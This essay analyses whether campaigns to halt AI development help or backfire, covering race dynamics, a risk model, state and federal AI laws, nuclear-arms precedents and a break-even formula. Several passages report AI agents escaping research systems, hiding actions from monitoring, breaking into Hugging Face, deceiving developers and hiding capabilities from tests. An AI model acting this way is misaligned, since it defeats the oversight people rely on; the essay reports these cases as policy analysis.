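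Sanders may have helped by making the subject more prominent, and any fear of AI gives residents another reason to attend a meeting. But state legislators from both parties had already proposed moratoriums in 14 states in early 2026, before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their national bill in late March. Maine's House came within one vote of passing the first moratorium. The halt campaign seems to have benefited from this movement more than it caused it.

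### Do warnings speed up the race?

Some critics think that calls for a halt speed up AI development by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. Investors may conclude that they can make money from it, and governments that they must not let rivals build it first. This argument extends Bostrom's worry about strategic competition to companies.

The best evidence that warnings about AI can speed up its development comes from people who founded AI companies. In 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that December. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn about AI, had done more than anyone else to speed up the development of human-level AI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting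 many people interested in the subject, helping the British company DeepMind find funding, and playing an important part in the decision to start OpenAI.

OpenAI is one of at least four companies that owe something to the belief that AI is dangerous. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to develop AI more cautiously. A few weeks after signing the 2023 pause letter, Musk announced plans for an AI that would try to understand the universe, and argued that such a system would be unlikely to wipe out people. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within three months.

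These statements deserve some scepticism, because founders look good when they say they are building a dangerous technology to protect everyone else from it. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky was also partly a joke at the expense of a critic who wanted to shut his company down. But the 2015 email is better evidence of what Altman thought, because it was private and he had only Musk to impress.

The warnings that influenced these founders mostly came before the campaign for a halt, when few investors took human-level AI seriously. A warning could introduce the idea to people who had never considered it. By March 2023 ChatGPT had attracted about 100 million users, so investors could learn little new about AI's commercial potential from an open letter.

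Governments had noticed AI's importance too. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, five months before the letter. No senior official in either country is known to have said that calls for a halt persuaded the government to build AI faster. Officials might not admit this, but the timing makes it unlikely that they learned from the campaign that AI mattered.

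A failed campaign could still lead some people to reason as Altman did. His email combined two beliefs, that AI is dangerous and that nobody can stop it, and a person who holds both may decide to build it first and more carefully. A campaign that convinces people of the danger but visibly fails to stop development encourages both beliefs. This is probably a greater risk among engineers and wealthy donors than among ordinary voters, who can't start an AI company.

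### Growth since the 2023 letter

AI has improved greatly since the letter asked companies to pause. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month as the letter, the estimate was about three and a half minutes. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours. Spending has also risen, and the largest cloud companies have spent more than $1 trillion on data infrastructure since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware.

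This growth doesn't show that the campaign failed to slow AI development or that it sped up the race, though critics can cite it for either claim. Progress might have been faster still if nobody had objected, and ChatGPT's success would have drawn in money without any letter.

A campaign could have delayed AI by several weeks without the delay showing up in the best available measurements, which track the length of task that AI can manage. If that length doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, a two-week delay lowers the figure on any given day by about 8%. METR's correction to its own method in March 2026 changed some figures by more than that, lowering them by up to 20%.

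### What a delay is worth

Slower AI development is not always safer, although campaigners usually assume it is. Gan shows when it isn't, using a model in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts.

One of the rules he examines fixes how a company divides its computing power. The share for research that makes AI more capable falls from 50% to 7.7%, the share for safety research rises from 5% to 25%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Under this rule, development takes 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the chance of a catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, from 75% to just over 80%.

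Half of the danger in the model comes from the time people spend operating each AI system, which might escape control in any month. The slowdown lengthens that time at every level of capability, from two and a half times as long with the weakest systems to about 27% longer with the strongest. Weighted by how dangerous each level is, the average increase is about 35%. The danger from operating AI therefore rises from 0.69 to about 0.94 on Gan's running total, while the danger from advancing to stronger systems stays at 0.69 because the company makes the same advances. The new total of 1.63 corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−1.63), or about 80%.

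The result changes completely if safety researchers use the time well. The table shows how much each rule changes the probability of a catastrophe, in percentage points. Every rule except the last delays some stage of development by a year.

| Rule | Safety research achieves nothing | It is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes | It is as productive as he assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of computing power | +5.4 | −15.3 | −58.6 |
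| A year's pause, with the freed computing power used for safety research | −4.9 | −20.8 | −54.8 |
| A year's pause, with the freed computing power used for customers | −3.6 | −6.4 | −12.3 |
| The company may use only older models for its own research | +16.8 | +12.1 | −6.8 |
| More safety research, taken from customers' share, with no delay | 0 | −7.4 | −29.1 |

The pauses lower the risk even when nobody learns anything, because the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster. Forcing a company to use older models is the worst rule in the table because it slows development most near the end, when every extra month is dangerous.

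The last row is the most awkward for campaigners because moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers the risk by 29.1 points without any delay, half the benefit of the best rule. A year's pause lowers it by only 12.3 points if the company spends the time serving customers. In this model, the amount of safety research matters more than how long development takes.

This weakens the case for delay through blocked data centres, because opposition to a building doesn't make anyone do more safety research. Gan doesn't analyse this case, but his equations can be applied to it. Suppose opposition halved the growth rate of computing power, so that it doubled every 12 months instead of every six. This is far more than opponents have achieved so far. The 18-month path would then take about 22 and a half months. The chance of a catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 81% if safety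 research achieved nothing, but fall to about 71% if it were as productive as Gan assumes. The delay would start to help once safety research was roughly 60% as productive as he assumes, whereas fixed shares of computing power already help a great deal at 25%.

The answer therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that a month of it, at a company's usual level of effort, removes 8.3% of all later danger. He chose this figure to make his model match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which thinks that a good system of regulation could cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The large reductions in the right-hand column partly reflect that judgement, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

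The true figure would be very hard to measure, because researchers can't count catastrophes before and after a discovery. They could count lesser failures, such as how often a model breaks out of a test, but a method that prevents those might not work on a much more capable system. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. He may be right, since researchers can now study the kind of system they worry about, but that doesn't show how large the gain is.

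OpenAI's second pause is a small example of time used well. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its closed research systems, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. It is less clear how much danger this removed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked. Still, its engineers had 11 days to work on a known problem, while a company waiting for planning permission has no particular fault to repair.

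## Can a failed campaign leave stronger oversight behind?

People who campaign for a halt without expecting to win one often hope that governments will at least adopt milder rules. Oversight of AI companies has grown a good deal since the 2023 open letter. Governments have set up institutes to test new models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would submit to outside audits.

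The halt campaign probably deserves only a small share of the credit for these measures. The people who drafted them mostly cited expert panels, incidents and warnings from inside the industry, and several of the rules require little that the leading companies weren't already doing. The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s is a more encouraging example. It never won a freeze, but it probably led the Reagan administration to start arms talks sooner. It was also far larger than the campaign for an AI halt.

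### How a losing campaign can change policy

Officials may give campaigners less than they asked for. For example, a legislator whose voters demand a halt can support an audit law instead and tell them that she has acted. This can work even if nobody's opinion of audits improves, but only if she would lose something, such as votes, by ignoring the campaign. She is also likely to choose the measure that the industry opposes least, which may not be the most effective at reducing the danger.

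A campaign also leaves behind people with useful skills. To write its draft treaty, MIRI had to work out how inspectors could tell whether a chip was running an existing model or training a new one. A government that wanted even a modest limit on training would need to know this too.

Safety research may get more funding because it is the respectable alternative to stopping AI development. Bostrom expects this, and in Gan's economic model extra safety research greatly lowers the risk without any delay in development. But a company could respond to the pressure by funding work it would have done anyway, which mainly makes its products more reliable.

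Finally, a campaign can have a plan ready when a warning shot makes governments willing to act. This happened in 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Harvard researchers led by Ashton Carter, a future defence secretary, had just studied how those weapons might be lost or stolen. Carter briefed senators that November, three months after an attempted coup in Moscow, and within weeks Congress approved $400 million to help secure and dismantle the weapons.

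The benefit of such a plan is easy to overlook because the work may look wasted for years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance of a serious AI incident in the next five years, and that after one, governments would introduce compulsory testing 30% of the time without a plan and 40% of the time with one. Preparing the plan then raises the overall chance of testing by four percentage points, but there is a 60% chance that no serious incident occurs in that period and the plan goes unused.

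Greg Jensen, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, thinks governments won't act on AI until it starts killing people, according to Common Dreams. If he is right, having a plan ready may matter more than winning votes now. One such plan is Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal that developers post information about their training runs in a public database, where academics, auditors and rival companies could look for problems. But a government in a hurry might just as easily adopt a plan written by the industry.

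### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and to verify each other's compliance. Like the AI halt, it was a simple demand that two rivals stop together. The appeal led to one of the largest protest movements in American history. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York, and that year voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it.

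Congress was less willing to support a nuclear freeze. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983 it passed a weakened version by 278 to 149, but later the same month it voted to fund the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate set the resolution aside that October by 58 to 40. Walter Mondale supported a freeze in the 1984 presidential election and lost 49 states.

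In 1987, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. Historians disagree about whether the nuclear freeze movement helped bring it about.

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a history of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives it much of the credit. Reagan did respond to the protesters. In an April 1982 radio address, he told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them, and his administration opened talks on long-range weapons that June. Moderate Democrats in Congress, including Al Gore, also voted for the MX missile in return for a more flexible American position in those talks. The deal was close to a textbook concession, since the legislators were under pressure from a popular movement and settled for much less than it demanded.

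Other historians point to other causes. Reagan had proposed abolishing medium-range missiles in November 1981, after huge protests in Europe but before the American movement peaked. He also had a horror of nuclear war. Beth Fischer dates the change in his policy to the months after autumn 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise may have alarmed Moscow. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks that November, and real progress came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the freeze movement was already shrinking. Some historians think Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to bargain.

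There is fairly good evidence that the movement hastened the talks and softened Reagan's language, but much weaker evidence that it produced the 1987 treaty. The movement also left some things behind. Its main organisation merged with an older peace group and survives as Peace Action. Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator who had co-sponsored the freeze resolution in 1982, helped write the 1992 law that suspended American nuclear tests. Large foundations began to spend much more on research into avoiding nuclear war, and one of them, the Carnegie Corporation, supported the Harvard group that was ready in 1991. The foundations may have been responding to the same fears that drove the protests, so the movement can't be given all the credit for their spending.

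The campaign for an AI halt has less political support than the nuclear freeze campaign had. Most Americans supported a nuclear freeze, one chamber of Congress voted for it, and a major party's presidential candidate adopted it. Hardly any Americans want AI stopped completely, so officials have less reason to offer concessions to supporters of a halt.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. The plan was a government proposal, but many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control.

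The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and objected to losing its veto. In December a UN commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) eventually began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must let its inspectors check their nuclear material. The agency's founding statute also allows it to take custody of surplus material. This closely resembles Baruch's idea, so diplomats in the 1950s had an earlier proposal to build on.

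The case against crediting the Baruch Plan for later nuclear oversight is stronger. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, after the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device, and he wanted it to spread civilian nuclear technology as well as control it. Negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty owed more to Irish diplomacy, the Cuban missile crisis and China's first test in 1964. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Baruch adapted, had also concluded that inspection alone would not work because each country would fear that the others were cheating. The world nevertheless adopted inspection, while five countries kept their weapons.

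Twenty-four years passed between Baruch's speech and the treaty that revived ideas from his failed plan. That precedent offers little comfort to campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organisations, started in 2013 to seek a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Governments began discussing the subject in Geneva the next year, under a convention whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for further talks in the UN General Assembly and only three voted against, but several of the countries with the most advanced armies have resisted a binding treaty. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by the end of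 2026, and none is in force as the year ends.

The best evidence that the campaign had an effect is how quickly diplomats took up a subject that no international forum had been discussing. Its effect on what armies do is harder to show. The Pentagon's rule that commanders must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is dated 21 November 2012, only two days after the Human Rights Watch report that helped lead to the campaign, so officials must have drafted the rule before the report came out.

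Something similar to the campaign's demand came up again in November 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI.) No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, so nobody can hold either government to it. The campaign may have supplied the idea of human control, but two nuclear powers have an obvious reason of their own not to let a machine start a war.

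### From the open letter to Bletchley Park

The 2023 letter asked for a pause, but it also urged governments to create AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, set up an auditing system and fund safety research. Several of these measures have since come about in some form, though policy researchers had recommended most of them before the letter.

The clearest sign that the letter influenced lawmakers is a reply published in April 2023 by a group of members of the European Parliament, including the two who led its work on the EU's AI Act. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its main message that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules for the most general models and asked for an international summit. Under the AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must now assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.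 But European governments had already proposed rules for general-purpose AI in December 2022, so the letter at most strengthened an existing plan.

Britain hosted the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and 26 other countries, along with the EU, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration did not oblige them to do anything. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes. Both institutes began by testing models only when companies agreed, and both have since dropped "safety" from their names.

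Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, explained his reasons in a speech the week before the summit, quoting the one-sentence warning about extinction that hundreds of experts had signed that May. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed it too, and it didn't ask anyone to stop. Sunak also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the team that became the British institute. Hogarth had published an essay in April arguing that the race towards "God-like AI" must slow down. So Sunak was willing to hire a critic of the race, but he took up the critics' case for research into the danger rather than their call to slow down.

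### State laws and the people who wrote them

American states went further than Britain by making some duties compulsory. The next table combines the requirements in Nolan's *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (2025), The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text of that law.

| Law | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
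|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers publish a framework, register with the state and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration has opened |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits of compliance | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
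| California, SB 813 | A state agency sets criteria for recognising independent verifiers, but no developer has to hire one | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

None of these laws limits how capable a model may become or how much computing power a company may use to train it.

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stronger bill that did not call for a halt. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he appointed a panel of experts, and Senator Wiener based SB 53 largely on the panel's report. SB 813 also grew out of the panel's work. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes McNerney as saying that the law puts one of the panel's main recommendations into practice.

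McNerney also said that people had learned "just this week" that powerful AI systems threaten humanity. He was speaking on 9 September 2026, when insiders' warnings were widely reported. But the state senate had given the bill final approval on 30 August, by 37 votes to none, so that week's warnings can't have persuaded the legislators. At most they made it easier for the governor to sign. The bill had also become milder. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Newsom signed a companion bill the same day that sets up a public register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

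New York's law lost more of its strength. The legislature passed a stricter version in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul approved it only after a significant rewrite, according to Palfreyman's *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* (2026). The original would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text contains no such ban. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and that the legislature brought it into line with California's law. Legislators accepted the weaker rule as a concession to the governor.

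The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cites concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. It states that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that the law is needed because not all of them disclose enough. The drafters shared the fear of catastrophe with campaigners for a halt, but based their remedy on what the companies were already doing.

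Parts of the RAISE Act still go beyond that practice. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. But the duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It is doubtful that OpenAI would have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face under these definitions.

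New York is at least preparing to enforce its law. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties are small for companies with billions in revenue, but a company that ignored the law would also have to explain itself publicly.

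### Washington's change of tone

The White House opposed even mild rules early in 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. In February the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

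By June Trump had signed an order for the federal government to review powerful models before their release. He had abolished a similar review 17 months earlier, according to PPC Land. A draft in May gave the government 90 days for each review. Trump postponed signing after the industry and David Sacks objected, and the final order allows 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). The order also set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, and Anthropic was then letting only selected partners use its Mythos model, so the immediate worry was probably hacking.

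The accord followed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mark Zuckerberg said at the White House that the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended. His remark was the closest any signatory came to saying that public pressure mattered, and it was about trust in the product.

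CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) sets out the timetable the companies accepted when they met officials again on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The controls are supposed to ensure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is what happened at Hugging Face. This suggests that the incident shaped the accord more than any demand for a halt did.

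Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the arrangement and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but her question is fair because a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which may be stronger oversight than a yearly audit. Evaluators who are present during training can notice problems that an audit would miss. Amodei offered this in September as the first step of his plan for pacing, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. No law requires either company to keep its promise or to act on what the evaluators find.

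The US–Chinese agreement that month had even less substance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on development. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports.

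A hotline could still help campaigners later, because two governments that have reported incidents to each other for a few years will find it easier to negotiate inspections than two that have never discussed the subject. Campaigners for a treaty had asked Washington and Beijing to talk, but so had many people who oppose a halt.

### Would these rules have come anyway?

Incidents best explain the timing of the federal measures. Between February and September, the White House went from blocking a transparency bill in Utah to announcing audits, while AI models became much better at hacking and broke into real companies. The campaign also grew over this period, and Sanders announced his proposed ban more than two weeks before the accord. A president who wanted to look responsive without accepting a law might well have offered a voluntary deal. But the ban had no chance of passing, and the heads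 of the AI companies were also asking for restraint, with an election five weeks away.

The industry's preference for mild rules explains more of what the laws contain. Large developers can accept laws that mostly require them to publish what they already write, especially if the alternative is a different law in every state. The preference isn't universal. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

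The new laws also match the plan that moderates were already following. Leicht recommends starting with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then building a closely supervised market for independent assessments, and only later making targeted rules to fix the problems assessors find. SB 53 and the RAISE Act belong to the first stage, and SB 813 and the Illinois law belong to the second. In spring 2026, as the moratorium bill appeared, he wrote that the first stage was going "pretty well". California and New York had already passed their laws by then, so the bill did not contribute to their passage.

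The halt campaign may still have contributed. The 2023 letter made it less embarrassing for politicians to discuss catastrophe, and the drafters in New York and at Bletchley Park both used that word. An extinction warning signed by the companies' leaders probably did more, since officials could cite it without endorsing a pause. The European Parliament's reply is the only case here in which people who wrote a law responded directly to a demand to stop.

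### Can mild rules use up the demand for stronger ones?

A concession can also weaken a campaign, because voters may stop pressing officials who have already done something. Campaigners may then be left with a weak rule in place of their strong demand. After the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, most protest against testing faded, even though the tests continued. The sociologist David Meyer argues that the nuclear freeze movement lost force in a similar way, as politicians adopted its language and the administration returned to arms control. Members of the House could vote for a freeze and still vote for the MX missile in the same month.

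AI may face the same danger. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters safety standards as an alternative, support for banning local data centres fell by a third. The administration can point to the accord when anyone asks for a law, and audits by a friendly firm could reassure people who ought to stay worried.

So far, though, demands in Washington have grown since the accord. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties have founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, partly to respond quickly when AI systems go wrong. Two months is too short to show that the accord won't dampen these demands, particularly with an election in between.

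Mild rules can also make it easier to introduce stronger ones later. New York's law gives the new oversight office broad power to write further regulations, and from 2028 it must report every year on what it has learned and recommend any changes to the law. An official who reads the companies' risk summaries every quarter will be better prepared to design a limit on dangerous training than one who starts after a disaster. If the summaries reveal little, the office can ask the legislature to require more information.

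Much therefore depends on whether a mild rule leaves room for a stricter one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. The original version would have set national duties for developers of the largest models while barring states from adding their own on transparency, audits or incident reports. On 19 November Trahan, a Democrat, proposed making the federal duties a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that her new version would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes. Without Republican support, the bill may pass the new House and still fall short of 60 votes in the Senate.

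## Is the campaign worth running if it will probably fail?

People who think an AI catastrophe is very likely can reasonably support a campaign for a halt even if it has only a few percent chance of success. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely need much better odds, unless they expect the campaign to do some good even if it fails. A short calculation shows this difference, but it requires an estimate of how much harm a failed campaign would do, and nobody has a good one. Campaigners can limit that harm through their demands and conduct.

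### The break-even chance

Suppose a campaign has a probability p of producing a lasting halt. The halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by G percentage points. Failure would raise the risk by C points, after subtracting any good the failed campaign does. On average, the campaign then lowers the risk by

pG − (1 − p)C

which is above zero when

p > C / (G + C)

Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 90%, thinks a halt would cut it to 30%, and expects a failed campaign to raise it to 92%. The reduction from a halt (G) is 60 percentage points and the increase from failure (C) is 2, so the break-even chance of success is 2/62, or about 3%. An optimist puts the risk at 10%, thinks a halt would cut it to 2%, and expects failure to raise it to 12%. G is then 8 and C is 2, so the break-even chance is 2/10, or 20%.

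If both think the campaign has a 5% chance of success, the pessimist expects it to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1.1 percentage points, and the optimist expects it to raise the risk by 1.5. They reach opposite conclusions even though they agree on the campaign's odds and on the damage failure would do. The numbers are illustrative, but some people who warn about AI consider catastrophe almost certain, while surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5–10%.

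A higher estimate of the risk lowers the break-even chance because a halt could reduce the risk by more and a failed campaign could raise it by less. The pessimist sees only a 10% chance of survival, so C can't exceed 10. Even if failure made catastrophe certain, the break-even chance would be 10/70, or about 14%. The optimist's C can be much higher. If failure raised the risk from 10% to 30%, the optimist's break-even chance would be 71%.

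Giving both people the same C may also be wrong, because two points are a fifth of the pessimist's estimated chance of survival but only a small part of the optimist's. If failure instead removed 2% of each person's estimate, C would be 0.2 points for the pessimist and 1.8 points for the optimist, and the thresholds would be about 0.3% and 18%.

Someone who can't decide between the two views should end up closer to the pessimist. If she gives each view an equal chance of being right, her average G is 34 and her threshold is about 6%. The high estimate strongly affects this average, so it deserves more scrutiny than it gets from people who already accept it.

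### What else the money and people could do

If a failed campaign does more good than harm, C is below zero, and the campaign lowers the risk however small its chance of success. It could still be a poor use of resources. Suppose the same money and people would otherwise have gone into alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and that this would have lowered the risk by A points. The campaign is then the better choice only if

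p > (C + A) / (G + C)

| Effect of failure on the risk | Pessimist's threshold | Optimist's threshold | Pessimist's, if research would have saved 1 point | Optimist's, if research would have saved 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 0.5 points | none | none | 0.8% | 7% |
| Raises it by 0.5 points | 0.8% | 6% | 2.5% | 18% |
| Raises it by 2 points | 3% | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Raises it by 5 points | 8% | 38% | 9% | 46% |

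In practice the two would probably disagree about A as well. Pessimists are usually pessimistic because they doubt alignment research will succeed in time, so they give up little by campaigning. Optimists often expect the research to work.

MIRI is an example of this trade-off. It began with technical alignment research and moved towards policy and public communication from 2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Anyone who thought its technical work was promising has reason to count the move as a loss. Most protesters take less away from alignment research by campaigning, since few of them would otherwise have been doing it.

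Joining a campaign is also a different decision from starting one. Suppose the pessimist thinks the campaign has only a 2% chance of success, so that on average it raises the risk by 0.76 points. A large new donor raises the chance to 2.1%, but also raises the risk added by a failure from 2 points to 2.02. On average, the campaign now raises the risk by 0.72 points. It can therefore make sense to support a campaign that nobody should have started, if the support reduces the risk more by making success likelier than it increases the risk by making failure worse.

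### Where the rule is weakest

C is an average over the three kinds of failure, which may have very different effects. Suppose a critic thinks that an ignored campaign lowers the risk by half a point, a partial restriction raises it by four points and a halt that lapses raises it by six. If 80% of failures are ignored campaigns, 15% are partial restrictions and 5% are lapsed halts, C is 0.5. A more influential campaign is harder to ignore, so the shares might become 50%, 40% and 10%. C would then rise to almost 2, and the optimist's threshold would rise from 6% to about 20%. On these assumptions, a campaign becomes less worth running if it gains influence without getting much closer to a halt.

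The harms would also tend to occur together. Suppose there are five harms, each with a 10% chance of adding four points of risk. The average increase is two points whether they are independent or all occur together, but if they occur together, there is a 10% chance of a 20-point increase. Adding up separate harms can count the same event twice. If a senator rejects a testing bill because she no longer trusts people who warn about AI, her decision could be counted under both backlash and discrediting.

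The harms of a failed campaign can also arrive sooner than the benefits. A backlash can defeat a bill within months, while a draft treaty may be useful only years later, after a serious incident. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years should therefore give little weight to most of the slower benefits. Those benefits matter more over twenty years, by which time voters may have forgotten the backlash.

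The value of a halt is also hard to estimate. In Gan's model of agreements, two countries that race at full speed face an 80% risk of catastrophe. If both pause for two years and continue their safety research, the risk falls to 7%, provided the first country to finish developing top-level AI can then protect everyone. If the other country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, the risk after the same pause is 79%. This figure is much higher partly because Gan assumes that the trailing country learns about safety half as fast.

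The rule also ignores the people alive today who would die during a halt. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, so about 22% of them would die during a ten-year halt. If superintelligence would have saved them, as he supposes, the halt lowers a typical person's chance of living to benefit by the optimist's estimates, from 90% to 76%, but raises it by the pessimist's, from 10% to 55%. An optimist who shares Bostrom's assumptions and cares only about people now alive should therefore oppose a ten-year halt even if the campaign is certain to succeed. Someone who also counts future generations would give these deaths much less weight.

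The chance of success may shrink as AI improves. Roussel and colleagues find that states are more willing to pause when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, and when winning the race brings a smaller advantage. Campaigners who insist that superintelligence is close may therefore weaken one of a government's reasons to pause.

Finally, critics and supporters disagree about whether C is positive or negative. This matters much more to the optimist. If C is one point instead of minus one, the threshold rises from zero to 1.6% for the pessimist and to 11% for the optimist.

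### Conditional demands and "if-then" pacing

A campaign can ask governments to stop AI development now, or to agree now to stop it if a model gains a specified capability, such as being able to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help.

A conditional demand should attract more support, because nobody has to give anything up today and people who think AI will never reach the threshold have little reason to object. It also lets researchers study stronger models before the halt. Even a failed campaign may leave better tests for the capability. These are good reasons to expect a higher p and a lower C.

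However, a conditional halt is harder to explain in a slogan, and a large public campaign might reduce it to "stop AI" anyway. Companies can dispute whether a model has reached the threshold for a halt, and a capable model might hide what it can do. If the tests fail to detect the danger, the halt comes too late and G is smaller.

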